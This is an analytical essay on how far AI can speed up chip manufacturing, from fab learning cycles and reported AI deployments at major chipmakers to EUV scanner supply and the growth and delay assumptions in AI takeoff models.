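Suppose a learning cycle consists of 90 days of processing and 30 days of analysis, so a fab can complete about three cycles a year, one after another. If AI eliminated the analysis time, each cycle would take 90 days instead of 120, and learning would be a third faster. AI that did the analysis ten times faster would shorten each cycle to 93 days, a gain of 29%. Doing the analysis a thousand times faster would add only about 4 percentage points to that gain.

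Even learning the full third faster raises output only modestly. Suppose a process starts volume production with 0.2 defects per cm² and the defect density halves every six months. Over the first two years, the average yield of an 8 cm² chip is 63%. If learning is a third faster, the density halves every four and a half months and the average yield is 70%. The fab then produces about 12% more good chips from the same number of wafers. For a 1 cm² chip, the gain is less than 2%.

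Faster processing would help more and would also make AI's analysis more valuable. The table keeps analysis at 30 days and uses Rapidus's two targets for comparison.

| Days of processing | Cycles a year with 30 days of analysis | Cycles a year with no analysis time | Gain from removing the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 33% |
| 50 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 60% |
| 15 | 8.1 | 24.3 | 200% |

If processing takes 15 days, the engineers' thinking becomes the main bottleneck and AI could triple the pace. But processing this fast is still only a promise for complete 2-nanometre wafers. Rapidus plans to process every wafer individually, while other fabs handle some steps in batches. According to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, this lowers the throughput of some tools, raises costs and could lengthen production cycles. Urgent lots are fast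 partly because other lots wait for them, so a fab can't treat every lot as urgent.

### Fewer and shorter cycles

The calculation above assumes that engineers need as many cycles as before and must finish each one before starting the next. Neither has to be true, which is the most convincing argument for a large AI effect.

Engineers can sometimes answer a question without finishing a wafer. In a short-loop experiment, they run only the steps that matter for that question and then measure the result. At 1.5 days per layer, a test that needs five layers takes about a week instead of four months. Transistors sit below most of the wiring, so engineers can measure them long before a chip is complete. Rapidus had working transistors by 10 July 2025, 12 days after it started its first lot, according to Converge Digest. But Rapidus started with a process derived from IBM's, and Tom's Hardware's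 *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports that more than 150 of its engineers had gone to New York to learn it.

Fabs also run experiments in parallel. They can start a new lot every day and vary the settings between its wafers. With enough lots in progress, results arrive every day, although each one tests an idea from months earlier. TSMC's progress on A14 suggests that its engineers already work this way. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* reports that test transistors had reached more than 85% of target performance in April 2026 and close to 90% in July. Three months is less than a typical 120-day cycle, so the improvement probably came from lots already under way in April, partial runs or priority lots.

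TSMC's 2nm process, N2, allows another kind of parallel learning. According to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), TSMC is ramping up N2 in five fab phases at once, with identical recipes, tools and yield-management methods. A fix that works in one phase should then work in the others, and five phases produce more data than one. But trying different settings in each phase would make them no longer identical, so TSMC has to balance experiments against consistency.

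Parallel work helps less when each step depends on the result of the one before. If a fault in an early layer hides one in a later layer, engineers must fix the first before they can see the second. Trammell's limit on how much research people can usefully do at once applies here.

AI could still reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments, as the algorithms did for the engineer in Lam Research's etching game, or by rejecting bad ideas in simulation. The next table shows how this might affect a problem that would otherwise take ten full cycles in a row.

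| What changes | Cycles in a row | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 full | 1,200 | |
| No time spent on analysis | 10 full | 900 | 1.3× |
| Half as many cycles | 5 full | 600 | 2× |
| Half as many cycles and no time spent on analysis | 5 full | 450 | 2.7× |
| As above, with short loops of 15 days replacing three cycles | 2 full, 3 short | 225 | 5.3× |

This fivefold speed-up would not require faster lithography scanners or a new kind of fab, so the 90 days of processing do not limit AI to speeding up learning by a third. But the cycle counts in the table are invented, and nobody has shown that AI can make such reductions across a whole process. Fabs have long used short loops and parallel lots, so AI's contribution is only what it adds to them.

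Fabs will also still need to run some full cycles. Appleyard and colleagues found that even familiar groups of steps could behave unexpectedly when engineers combined them with new ones, and engineers can't see this in a short loop that leaves out the later steps. A new product also has to pass performance and endurance tests before it goes on sale.

Rapidus's first years of production will test how much faster a fab can learn. In a press release, Rapidus (2025) describes adjusting a single wafer, inspecting it and then applying the change to the rest. The company also plans to feed data from every wafer into AI models. Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* says that reaching a commercial yield now takes about a year at advanced nodes, compared with 3 to 6 months at mature ones, and that Rapidus aims to return to the shorter time. If Rapidus succeeds, it would show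 that fabs can learn two to four times faster than is now usual, but it would be hard to separate AI's contribution from that of the single-wafer tools.

Companies might also use faster learning to start selling earlier instead of reaching a higher yield. In Appleyard and colleagues' simulation, late entry cost memory makers more than poor starting yields did, because prices fell so quickly. Some manufacturers therefore moved processes into the factory before they fully understood them. AI could then bring an earlier launch with the same number of defects, and a chart that starts at volume production would not show that gain.

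For a new node, the ramp is only part of the delay. If AI halved the one to two years that TSMC needs to ramp up a fab, the five to seven years that a node such as A14 takes would shrink by only six to twelve months. AI could save more time by reducing the number of cycles during development, but engineers have the fewest wafers to learn from at that stage.

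## What chipmakers report from AI in working fabs

Fabs already use AI for some of the routine thinking in a learning cycle, such as sorting images of defects, predicting measurements and tracing faults to a machine. Chip shortages give companies a reason to use more of it. SK hynix, a large South Korean memory chip maker, is expanding its fabs. But its head of digital transformation, Doh Seung-yong, said in The Korea Times' *SK hynix set to build autonomous chip plant by 2030* (2026) that new fabs take so long to build and ramp up that the company must also get more out of its existing ones.

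TSMC's fabs matter most for AI chips, but the company publishes few figures on the effects of AI there. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says it uses AI to analyze yield, control processes, detect equipment failures and inspect wafers, among other things, but not how much any of these uses improved yield or output. Most of the available numbers come from memory makers and from companies that sell the technology.

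### Inspection

After some manufacturing steps, inspection tools take images of the wafer, and software sorts anything unusual into categories such as particles, scratches and harmless variations. Image-recognition models can check far more images than engineers could. But defects look different when the process or inspection tool changes, so engineers have to label new examples and retrain the model.

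According to NVIDIA (2026), TSMC uses NVIDIA's vision software to improve detection of nanometre-scale defects and reduce relabelling and retraining. NVIDIA gives no figure for either improvement.

The American memory maker Micron reports in its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that it analysed five times as many wafer images as a year earlier and doubled the useful data it collected from its fab tools. Micron says this improves yield, but doesn't say by how much. If most of the increase came from taking more images of each wafer, engineers would get more evidence from the same number of test wafers, which could ease one limit on learning.

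### Virtual metrology and process control

Measuring a wafer precisely takes time. At SK hynix it used to take tens of minutes per wafer, so the company measured only a small fraction of them and assumed the rest were fine, according to Asia Economy's *AI Transformed Yields... The Future of Manufacturing Shown by Hynix*, an interview with Younghan Kim, chief executive of the AI company Gauss Labs. Virtual metrology fills the gap by predicting the measurement from data that the machine records anyway. For a step that deposits a thin film, it works roughly like this:

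1. Sensors record conditions such as temperature, pressure and gas flow while the machine coats a wafer.
2. A model predicts the film's thickness from these readings and the machine's history.
3. A controller compares the prediction with the target and adjusts the settings for the next wafer, which engineers call run-to-run control.
4. Real measurements of a few wafers show how accurate the predictions are, and the model updates itself.

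If the model predicts that a film is 1% too thick, the controller can shorten the next deposition slightly. Without the prediction, the error might continue until the fab measures a wafer and detects it.

SK hynix has used Gauss Labs' system for thin-film deposition since December 2022. Feeding the system's predictions into process control reduced variability by about 29% and raised yield by an unstated amount, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 2.0*. Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs* reports that the system has made predictions for more than 50 million wafers, so this is more than a pilot project. But the 29% figure compares the same process before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. Gauss Labs also sells the system, and SK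 hynix is one of its investors.

How much such a reduction raises yield depends on how much variation the step can tolerate. Suppose film thickness follows a bell curve around its target, and chips fail if the thickness is off by more than two standard deviations. About 4.6% of chips then fail at that step, and a 29% smaller standard deviation cuts this to 0.5%. If chips can tolerate three of the original standard deviations, the same reduction cuts failures from 0.27% to almost zero, which barely changes the yield.

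But small losses add up over hundreds of steps. If 100 steps each ruined 0.27% of chips independently, they would together ruin about 24%. Extending the same control to every step could make a large difference, but the reported 29% applies only to thin-film deposition.

SK hynix (2026) summarises two conference papers from February 2026 that extend the method, using data from the company's production lines. One uses virtual metrology to find differences between machines that perform the same step, which were hard to see when the company measured few wafers. The other explains which inputs drive a model's predictions of overlay, the alignment between layers, so that engineers can trace an error to its cause. SK hynix has used this second method in production since 2025. Both papers are more technical than a press release but no more independent, because employees of SK hynix and Gauss Labs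 wrote them.

TSMC applies machine learning to process control as well. NVIDIA describes a system that condenses hundreds of thousands of process parameters, from thousands of steps, into inputs for TSMC's models. NVIDIA reports a "significant reduction in process variation" but doesn't say how large it was.

### Maintenance and scheduling

In Asia Economy's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026), Doh says that AI built on engineers' expertise has more than halved the time SK hynix needs for tasks such as maintaining machines and analysing defects. This could mean that machines are out of service for less than half as long, or only that engineers diagnose faults in less than half the time.

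If a machine is out of service 10% of the time and AI halves all of that downtime, the machine is available 95% of the time instead of 90% and can process 5.6% more wafers. If finding the fault takes only a third of the downtime and AI halves just that part, the machine can process 1.9% more. Either way, the fab produces more chips only if that machine was a bottleneck.

Scheduling software decides which lot each machine should process next. Scheduling is hard because lots return to the same types of machine many times, and a choice that keeps one machine busy can create a queue at another. TSMC has added AI to its dispatching system and says the system can now consider more of the fab at once and calculate faster. NVIDIA reports "notable improvements in fab productivity" from running TSMC's scheduling calculations on NVIDIA chips.

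Better scheduling could be one of AI's more valuable uses, since wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting. But neither company says how much sooner wafers finish or how many more wafers the fab produces. Judging the benefit would require both figures, because a fab can shorten its queues by starting fewer wafers.

### Computational lithography

Light spreads as it passes a mask's fine features, so a sharp corner on the mask prints as a rounded one. Engineers use computational lithography to distort the mask pattern in advance so the printed shape matches the design. The calculations for a typical set of masks can take 30 million hours of processor time or more, according to ICT Business' *AMD Achieves First TSMC N2 Product Silicon Milestone*.

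NVIDIA's cuLitho software moves this work from ordinary processors (CPUs) to GPUs. In 2024, NVIDIA reported that cuLitho had sped up the calculations in joint tests with TSMC, 45-fold for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60-fold for another kind of mask. NVIDIA also said that 350 of its systems could replace 40,000 CPU systems. Samsung reports a 20-fold gain from using cuLitho in its own lithography software.

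In June 2026, NVIDIA reported a far smaller gain from TSMC's use of cuLitho, a 20 to 50% improvement in cost-effectiveness or cycle time over CPUs at the same cost of ownership. NVIDIA doesn't explain the difference, but the price of GPUs is probably part of it. If one GPU system did the work of 45 CPU systems but cost as much as 35, the same budget would buy 29% more calculation. Preparing a mask may also include work that cuLitho doesn't speed up. For a fab with a fixed budget, 20 to 50% is the more relevant figure.

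Much of the gain comes from running established physics calculations on faster chips, not from AI. According to NVIDIA, adding a generative AI model that proposes a nearly correct mask doubled the speed again, but conventional physical methods still produce the final version. TSMC's chemistry simulations for new materials run 50 times faster on average with another NVIDIA library. In these cases, chips are helping to make better chips, but without the AI researchers that drive the hardware feedback loop in takeoff models.

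Calculating masks 45 times faster may not make a new node ready much sooner. Suppose a learning cycle takes 120 days, as in the earlier example with 90 days of processing and 30 of analysis. Suppose also that calculating new masks adds 30 days when engineers change the printed pattern, but that only one cycle in five needs new masks, because many experiments, such as a longer etch, can use the existing ones.

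| Speed-up of the mask calculation | Days to calculate masks | Days for five cycles | Overall gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 630 | |
| 1.2× | 25 | 625 | 0.8% |
| 1.5× | 20 | 620 | 1.6% |
| 45× | 0.7 | 601 | 4.9% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 600 | 5.0% |

The possible gain is only 5%, and the 45-fold speed-up achieves nearly all of it. The real gain could be smaller, because a fab can process a wafer's first layers while computers work on the masks for later ones.

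Faster calculation can also improve the masks themselves. Curved shapes can print more accurately than simple rectangles but take more computing to design. TSMC is working on curved mask patterns for A14 and later nodes, so the benefit may be a denser chip or a higher yield instead of an earlier launch, and a measure of calculation speed would not capture it.

### Language-model agents

Most of the systems described so far do one narrow task. Language-model agents could take on more varied work, such as reading maintenance records, querying a fab's databases and proposing what to check next. Chipmakers have begun to use these agents, but mostly in tests or in work outside the wafer fab.

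In the summer of 2025, SK hynix launched a beta version of an equipment maintenance agent as part of a set of in-house AI services. The company said its development and production sites were already using the services, according to Asia Economy's *SK hynix Completes Development of In-house Generative AI 'GaiA'*. TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking*, citing the South Korean outlet The Elec, reports that SK hynix began introducing agents on production lines in Cheongju in 2026. The company is testing whether the agents are effective and reliable, and expects to finish by the end of the year. These are back-end lines, which package and test chips after the fab has processed the wafers, so even a clear success would be little evidence of how agents would affect the development of a new node.

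TSMC says it is introducing generative AI to detect process variation and speed up engineering analysis, but it gives no figures. It is also hiring people to build AI agents, and one listing, *Senior Agent AI Engineer*, is for a job designing autonomous agents for its Arizona site. Micron reports productivity gains of "as much as" 30 to 40% in selected uses of generative AI, and gives writing code as its example.

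Samsung reports much larger savings, mainly in chip design. TrendForce, citing the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, describes a chip verification task that Samsung expected to take more than a month. Staff finished it in two days with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI also cut design time for some chips by about half.

One of Samsung's figures is closer to manufacturing. When engineers change a process, they have to update its process design kit, the files that tell chip designers what the process can make. Samsung's memory division has cut the time this update takes by more than 95%. Designers would learn about a process change sooner, but the fab would still need as long as before to find and test it.

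The Samsung results fit the expectation that AI will speed up chip design before it speeds up process development. But they are individual examples and don't show how much AI speeds up a typical project.

### Announced AI factories

Samsung and SK Group, SK hynix's parent, each plan an AI computing centre with more than 50,000 NVIDIA GPUs, which both companies call an AI factory. Samsung wants to use its centre partly to run a digital twin, a virtual copy of a fab continuously updated with real data. According to NVIDIA, the twin would help to plan operations, spot anomalies and organise the transport of materials. Samsung intends to expand this work "over the next few years". Most of it is still planned, apart from the reported 20-fold gain in computational lithography.

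SK Group's plans bear more directly on node timing. SK hynix is developing digital twins partly to ramp up production faster, according to NVIDIA (2025). In March 2026, Doh spoke of already using the virtual fab for simulation and for training AI. SK Telecom, an affiliate working on the project, describes an earlier stage. It has completed a proof of concept and plans commercial use in phases, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom applies digital twins to SK Hynix semiconductor fabs*. TSMC is only "exploring" a similar system, which would let engineers test tool layouts before installing the tools.

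SK hynix plans to have an autonomous fab by 2030, and Samsung (2026) wants to turn all of its factories into "AI-Driven Factories" by the same year. Samsung's plan covers the whole electronics company, not just its chip fabs. Samsung also requires toolmakers to include AI agents in newly ordered equipment, according to TrendForce. These commitments suggest that use of AI in fabs will grow, but they are not evidence that it has made production faster.

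### How good the evidence is

None of these production figures comes from an independent measurement or a controlled comparison of similar lines with and without AI. The best controlled evidence is still Lam Research's etching game, which used simulated wafers. The production figures come from real fabs, but it is much harder to tell what caused the results.

The people who report these results usually have something to gain. NVIDIA and Gauss Labs sell the systems they describe, and Micron was speaking to investors. TrendForce reports that SK hynix bases performance reviews for the staff who approve new equipment partly on whether they get AI software into use and how much it improves yield. These employees therefore have a reason to credit AI with improvements that might have happened anyway.

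Many of the figures also measure intermediate steps, such as images analysed, calculations per second and hours spent on diagnosis. These can all improve without the fab producing more good chips. SK hynix's 29% is more useful because it measures a change on the wafers themselves, but connecting it to the yield formula would still require knowing how many chips had been failing because of variation in the film.

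Chipmakers could run much better tests. SK hynix is introducing its agents in stages, so it could compare lines that have them with lines that don't yet. TSMC is ramping up N2 in five fab phases with the same recipes and tools, and could install a new diagnostic system in two of them first. If defects then fell faster in those two, AI would be a likely cause. Companies may already make such comparisons privately, but they have little reason to publish results that would help competitors.

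### Whether nodes arrive sooner

If AI had greatly accelerated process development, new nodes should be arriving more often. The table shows only major nodes, not refinements such as Intel 3 and TSMC's A16, which builds on N2.

| Node | Start of volume production | Time since the company's previous major node |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N5 | 2020 | About 2 years |
| TSMC N3 | Late 2022 | About 2½ years |
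| TSMC N2 | Late 2025 | About 3 years |
| TSMC A14 | Planned for 2028 | About 3 years |
| Samsung 3 nm | Mid-2022 | About 2 years |
| Samsung 2 nm | Late 2025 | About 3½ years |
| Intel 4 | 2023 | About 2 years |
| Intel 18A | Late 2025 | About 2 years |

At TSMC and Samsung, the intervals between process nodes grew longer while the companies were adopting more AI. Higher spending hasn't reversed the trend either. TSMC spent 21% more on research and development in 2025 than in 2024, but it still plans about three years between N2 and A14. TSMC says N2 entered production "as planned", so AI does not seem to have put it ahead of the company's own schedule.

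Intel kept to about two years, but it was catching up after its 10-nanometre process arrived years late. The dates are also imprecise, because each company decides what counts as volume production. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel began ramping up 18A even though it didn't expect yields to reach industry-standard levels until 2027.

Yield is a second test. In late 2025 Intel said that 18A's yield was improving by about 7% a month, which it described as the industry average for a new process, according to Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*. If each month's yield is 7% higher than the last, a yield of 40% takes about ten months to double. Intel reached this pace only after a period of erratic progress.

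Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said in June 2026 that the company would probably reach its yield milestones at least a quarter early, Barchart reports. Intel had set those milestones itself after a poor start, so beating them is weak evidence of unusually fast learning. SemiWiki describes how PDF Solutions' analytics software could help find the causes of yield loss on 18A-P, a later version of Intel's 18A process, but reports no measured effect.

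TSMC's public defect trends don't show a clear acceleration either, since N2's curve closely followed N3's.

The best public sign of faster learning comes from Micron, whose newest DRAM process, 1-gamma, reached mature yields 50% faster than the previous generation. If the previous generation had taken 12 months, 1-gamma would have taken either 8 months or 6, depending on whether "50% faster" refers to the speed or the time. Saving several months is valuable when memory is scarce, though a ramp of this length could not be shortened by a year and a half.

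Micron mentioned AI's contribution to yield in the same remarks but didn't say that AI caused the faster ramp. In later remarks, Micron described progressively faster yield ramps over four generations of DRAM and three of NAND, the type of memory used for storage. The trend therefore began before the recent wave of generative AI. Older machine learning, better tools or more experienced engineers may have contributed.

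The same improvement at TSMC would shorten a ramp of one to two years by 4 to 12 months. That would be worthwhile, but it is a small part of the time a new node takes.

### What this implies for stronger AI

Public data so far show no clear effect of AI on the timing of new nodes. This is good evidence that the systems in use up to 2025 did not transform process development. It is much weaker evidence about the AI that takeoff models assume, which can do all of a researcher's cognitive work.

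One reason is that nodes take years to develop. If N2 took as long as TSMC says a node like A14 takes, its development began around 2019 or 2020, and engineers had made most of the important choices before capable language models existed. AI agents started to enter fabs in 2025 and 2026. If engineers began developing a node with the help of agents in 2026, it would reach full production between 2031 and 2033 at the usual pace. AI could therefore already be having a large effect on development without having changed any launch date.

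A modest effect would also be easy to miss. If AI shortened six years of development by 5%, the node would arrive less than four months earlier. A new type of transistor or a late equipment delivery can easily shift the date by more than that. Nodes are also getting harder to develop, so AI might have prevented a longer delay even though the intervals between nodes grew, but nobody can observe how long N2 would have taken without AI.

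Stronger AI would also take on decisions that engineers now make. When a model classifies defects, engineers still decide what caused them and which experiment to run next. If AI made those decisions better than experienced engineers do, it could reduce the number of learning cycles, which would save much more time than faster analysis. Today's deployments provide little evidence on whether AI could do this.

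Chipmakers' reports provide some evidence about the obstacles that stronger AI would face. The mask calculation became tens of times faster in tests, but the reported gain in production was 20 to 50%, and the rest of development takes as long as before. A more capable AI would face the same limit if it only made individual calculations faster.

Adoption has also been gradual. SK hynix began using virtual metrology for thin films in 2022 and introduced its method for explaining overlay predictions in 2025. Better AI might shorten such gaps by writing the software and checking the data itself. But a fab would still have to check that the AI's decisions are safe, since a wrong adjustment can ruin many wafers before anyone notices.

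## Tool supply, fab construction and the delays models allow

A better manufacturing process adds no computing power until a fab has the machines to run it. Takeoff models therefore make assumptions about how fast the world can increase chip output and about the delay before a hardware improvement is manufactured. Davidson assigned a number to each in 2023. ASML's production plans and TSMC's construction projects now allow a rough check on both.

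### The 22% estimate

Davidson's best guess is that chip output could grow 22% a year after "wake up", when buyers would pay for every chip the industry could make. He would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. These rates are continuously compounded, so 22% means 25% more chips after one year and a doubling in a little over three years, while 40% means 49% more chips after one year.

The *Takeoff speeds report* compares four growth rates.

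| Evidence | Yearly growth | Range Davidson takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in wartime | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Number of fabs, if it doubles in the time needed to build one | 14–35% | 10–25% |

Davidson gives the first row the least weight, because weak demand held the industry back for much of that period. He averages the midpoints of the other three ranges, 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, to get 22%. He describes his figures for investment after "wake up" as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Each row has an obvious weakness.

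TSMC's revenue grew by 14% a year from 2011 to 2021, and by 29% a year in the last two years of that period. But a single company can grow by taking customers and experienced staff from its rivals, which the industry as a whole can't do. TSMC's workforce grew by only 8% a year, and Davidson doubts that output could grow by 30% a year for long without faster hiring. One way AI could raise the estimate is by doing the work of engineers whom a new fab would otherwise have to find and train.

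During the Second World War, munitions output grew by 20 to 45% a year in most of the countries Davidson checked, and by as much as 80% in the United States, which started from a low base. Much of this growth came from refitting existing factories, which isn't possible for the most advanced chips. The chip supply chain is also much more complicated.

The last row is based on a construction time of two to five years. If the number of fabs doubles in that time, the growth rate is ln 2 divided by the construction time, or 35% a year if construction takes two years and 14% if it takes five. Doubling this fast would require the staff of every existing fab to help set up another one while training new people, which Davidson considers aggressive.

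None of these comparisons involves AI working in factories. The 22% is therefore an estimate of how fast people could expand the industry if money were no obstacle, and the Full Takeoff Model adds only the boost from a faster-growing economy.

Forethought argues that twice as many robots could build twice as many fabs and robots. This argument is about whether growth would speed up, and it doesn't give a starting rate. It is equally consistent with an industry growing by 5% a year and one growing by 50%. Someone who accepts both claims could model chip output as growing by 22% a year at first, with the rate rising as robots take over more of the work.

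### The one-year delay

The Full Takeoff Model includes an adoption delay, the number of years between designing a better chip and releasing it commercially. Davidson's best guess is one year. His conservative value is 2.5 years, an estimate of how long a new fab takes to build. His aggressive value is zero, for designs that existing production lines can print almost immediately.

Davidson has explained that the one-year delay is an average across improvements that need new fabs and improvements that don't. If those that need a new fab take 2.5 years to reach production and the rest take no time, a one-year average means that 40% of improvements need a new fab. A model that applies the average to every improvement has none reaching production in the first year, when 60% would have no delay and the other 40% would arrive a year and a half later than modeled. This may not matter much over a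 decade, but in a two-year takeoff it mistimes both design and manufacturing improvements.

The delay also assumes that the machines for a new fab are available. A reader asked whether rapid hardware progress might also require new factories for the toolmakers. Davidson agreed that this could make the delay significantly longer, and that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

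Davidson and colleagues allow months for refitting fabs and years for building them, but they recognise that some steps take longer. Making the machines that make the machines that make EUV scanners takes longer than assembling the last parts of a fab, and basic materials science can take longer still to reach a product. They give two reasons why these slowest steps need not determine the overall rate of progress. The quicker steps would be automated first, and the resulting AI progress would then help shorten the slower ones. In many cases, the slow steps also contribute only a small share of progress.

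The second reason holds for materials science but not for lithography. Davidson and colleagues themselves count ASML's research, along with chip design, among the larger drivers of chip progress, and ASML's improvements can't take effect until new machines are installed. For lithography, the argument therefore depends on AI finding ways to build and install those machines faster.

How much today's delays matter depends on how far software advances first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a large burst of software progress over several months produces AI that can shorten the hardware delays before they limit progress, so the hardware loops start fast. In another, software progress stalls early, and overall progress continues at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until the hardware loops slowly accelerate. Present construction times are a good guide to the second scenario but a much weaker one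 to the first.

### How many EUV scanners ASML can build

ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners, which TSMC, Samsung and Intel all need for their most advanced chips. Most of the EUV scanners it makes are low-NA machines, the standard type, rather than newer high-NA machines, which print finer patterns. ASML (2026) reported in July that it had capacity for around 65 low-NA machines in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. It has the same plans, starting from around 130 machines in 2026, for its immersion scanners, which use deep ultraviolet light to print less demanding layers.

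That would mean about 85 low-NA machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to OC3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026), so 65 would be an increase of about 35%. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said the increase was more than 50% in a transcript from Earnings Whispers, perhaps because he excluded high-NA machines from the 2025 figure.

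The total number of scanners in use limits how many wafers fabs can process, and each year's shipments add to that total. The next table assumes a starting number of scanners, and also that ASML carries out the whole plan, that fabs retire no machines and that each new machine starts work as soon as it ships.

| EUV scanners in use at the start of 2026 | In use at the end of 2028 | Average growth per year |
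|---|---|---|
| 250 | 510 | 27% |
| 300 | 560 | 23% |
| 400 | 660 | 18% |

Davidson's 22% is 25% in these yearly terms, which fits ASML's plans well. But growth of 49% a year, the top of his range, would require about 150 new scanners in 2026, 220 in 2027 and 330 in 2028, starting from 300, or almost three times as many as ASML plans to build.

Wafer output could grow faster than the number of scanners, because ASML also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers. Strong demand for these upgrades pushed ASML's service and upgrade sales to €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, above its forecast. But a new process that uses more EUV layers needs more scanner time per wafer.

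Supply, not demand, now limits these numbers. In October 2026 Fouquet said that ASML's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML is now trying to go beyond the second 30% increase, and some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. This is close to the situation Davidson had in mind, in which the bottleneck is production rather than willingness to pay, although buyers might pay far more after a full "wake up".

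ASML has raised its production plans only slightly so far. In April it expected to ship 60 low-NA machines in 2026 and to have capacity for 80 in 2027, as RTÉ reported. After three months of very strong orders, it raised those numbers by about 8% and 6%. At the peak of the Covid boom, ASML could meet only about half of demand, and it then announced an expansion that it could activate when needed, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. Even this growth relies on that expansion, which is now well under way. Without it, ASML would probably have responded more slowly to a sudden rise in demand.

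### The supplier behind the supplier

ASML's output depends on its optics supplier as well as its own assembly work. The German company Zeiss is its sole supplier of EUV mirrors and other critical optics, and ASML acknowledges in its annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits how many systems it can produce. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that only two sites in the world, Oberkochen and Wetzlar, can build the optical columns. Zeiss is adding around 25,000 square metres at Oberkochen. The company broke ground in 2022, and staff moved into the first finished building four years later.

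The mirrors take months to make, and Zeiss can't easily scale up their production, but it expects to keep up. In *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*, van Gerven (2026) reports that a Zeiss executive pointed to the expansion at Oberkochen and to further capacity under construction at another site, and said the company could grow more if necessary. Zeiss may be able to keep up with the increases ASML has announced, but the executive's answer is less reassuring about a sudden tripling of demand, because the Oberkochen project took longer than TSMC usually needs to build a fab.

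This is the case Davidson conceded, in which toolmakers' factories have to grow before fabs can. A rule for chip output based only on fab construction times leaves out this constraint. If fabs can expand by 40% a year but the supply of optics supports only 25% growth, chipmakers will end up with finished buildings and too few scanners to fill them.

### From groundbreaking to production

TSMC's figures of two to three years to build a fab and one to two more to ramp it up total three to five years, within the two to five Davidson used. Individual projects vary by location and process. TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in Taiwan in early 2018 and began volume production there in 2020, a little over two years later. Its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took a little over two and a half years, from spring 2022 to the end of 2024. Its first Arizona fab took about three and a half years, from 2021 to late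 2024.

These projects differ too much to compare countries fairly. The Kumamoto fab makes older, simpler chips than the other two, and TSMC had never built an advanced fab in the United States before. But TSMC took over a year longer in Arizona than in Taiwan, so a good part of the delay can't come from the physics of making chips. Experienced contractors, nearby suppliers and quick permits seem to matter a lot.

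An EUV scanner takes more than a year to arrive after a customer orders it, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, and by July 2026 ASML had sold nearly all of its EUV output for 2027. A chipmaker can wait for its scanners while the building goes up, so the two delays can overlap. But a company that decided in late 2026 to equip an existing building would have to wait for an unreserved scanner or persuade another customer to give one up.

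The one-year adoption delay therefore covers very different cases.

| What the improvement needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| A new design on an existing process | Weeks until production starts |
| A change to equipment already in the fab | Months |
| A new EUV scanner | More than a year from order to delivery, then installation |
| A new fab | 2–3 years to build, then 1–2 years to ramp up |
| More capacity for EUV optics | About 4 years for the first new building at Oberkochen |

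A one-year delay is a reasonable average if most of the gains come from chip design. It is probably too short for manufacturing improvements, except those that work on existing machines. Davidson's conservative value of 2.5 years roughly matches the time it takes to build a fab, but leaves out most of the ramp-up in production.

### Why AI computing power grows so much faster

AI computing power has grown much faster than these figures seem to allow. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Davidson's 22% would multiply the number of chips by only 1.25 a year.

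Davidson's figure is for the number of chips of all kinds, while Epoch AI's is for the computing power of new AI chips. Better chips account for some of the difference. If computing power per chip grows at 28% a year, the GPU trend behind Davidson's estimate of r, that growth multiplies the total by another 1.32.

| Source of growth | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|
| More chips, at Davidson's 22% | 1.25 |
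| Better chips, at the GPU trend | 1.32 |
| Everything else | 1.52 |
| Total | 2.5 |

"Everything else" must include capacity that used to make other products. It may also reflect AI chips improving faster than the old GPU trend or using more silicon each, and advanced fabs growing faster than 22% for a time.

Broadcom supplies TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom's shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, and better chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth in computing power on a logarithmic scale. A fab takes longer than a quarter to build, so the extra chips must have come from fabs that were already running or about to start, or from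 stock.

Davidson expected this. In 2023 he saw the market for AI chips growing at about 30% a year but gave that figure little weight, because he thought AI chips were mostly displacing other chips. He extrapolated 15-fold growth in the AI chip market by 2030, but guessed that the world's total computing power would grow only about fivefold. The Full Takeoff Model accounts for some of this shift separately, by letting the largest training run use a rising share of the world's computing power. Replacing the 22% with Epoch AI's trend would therefore count part of the growth twice.

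AI chips can't keep taking wafers from other products forever. If AI's share of advanced wafers has to grow 1.52-fold a year to sustain the trend, AI chips would use every advanced wafer after five and a half years starting from a 10% share, or just over two years starting from 40%. Growth in AI compute would then fall to about 1.65-fold a year, unless chips improved or fabs expanded faster. It would probably slow before that, because makers of phones and other products would bid up the price of the remaining wafers.

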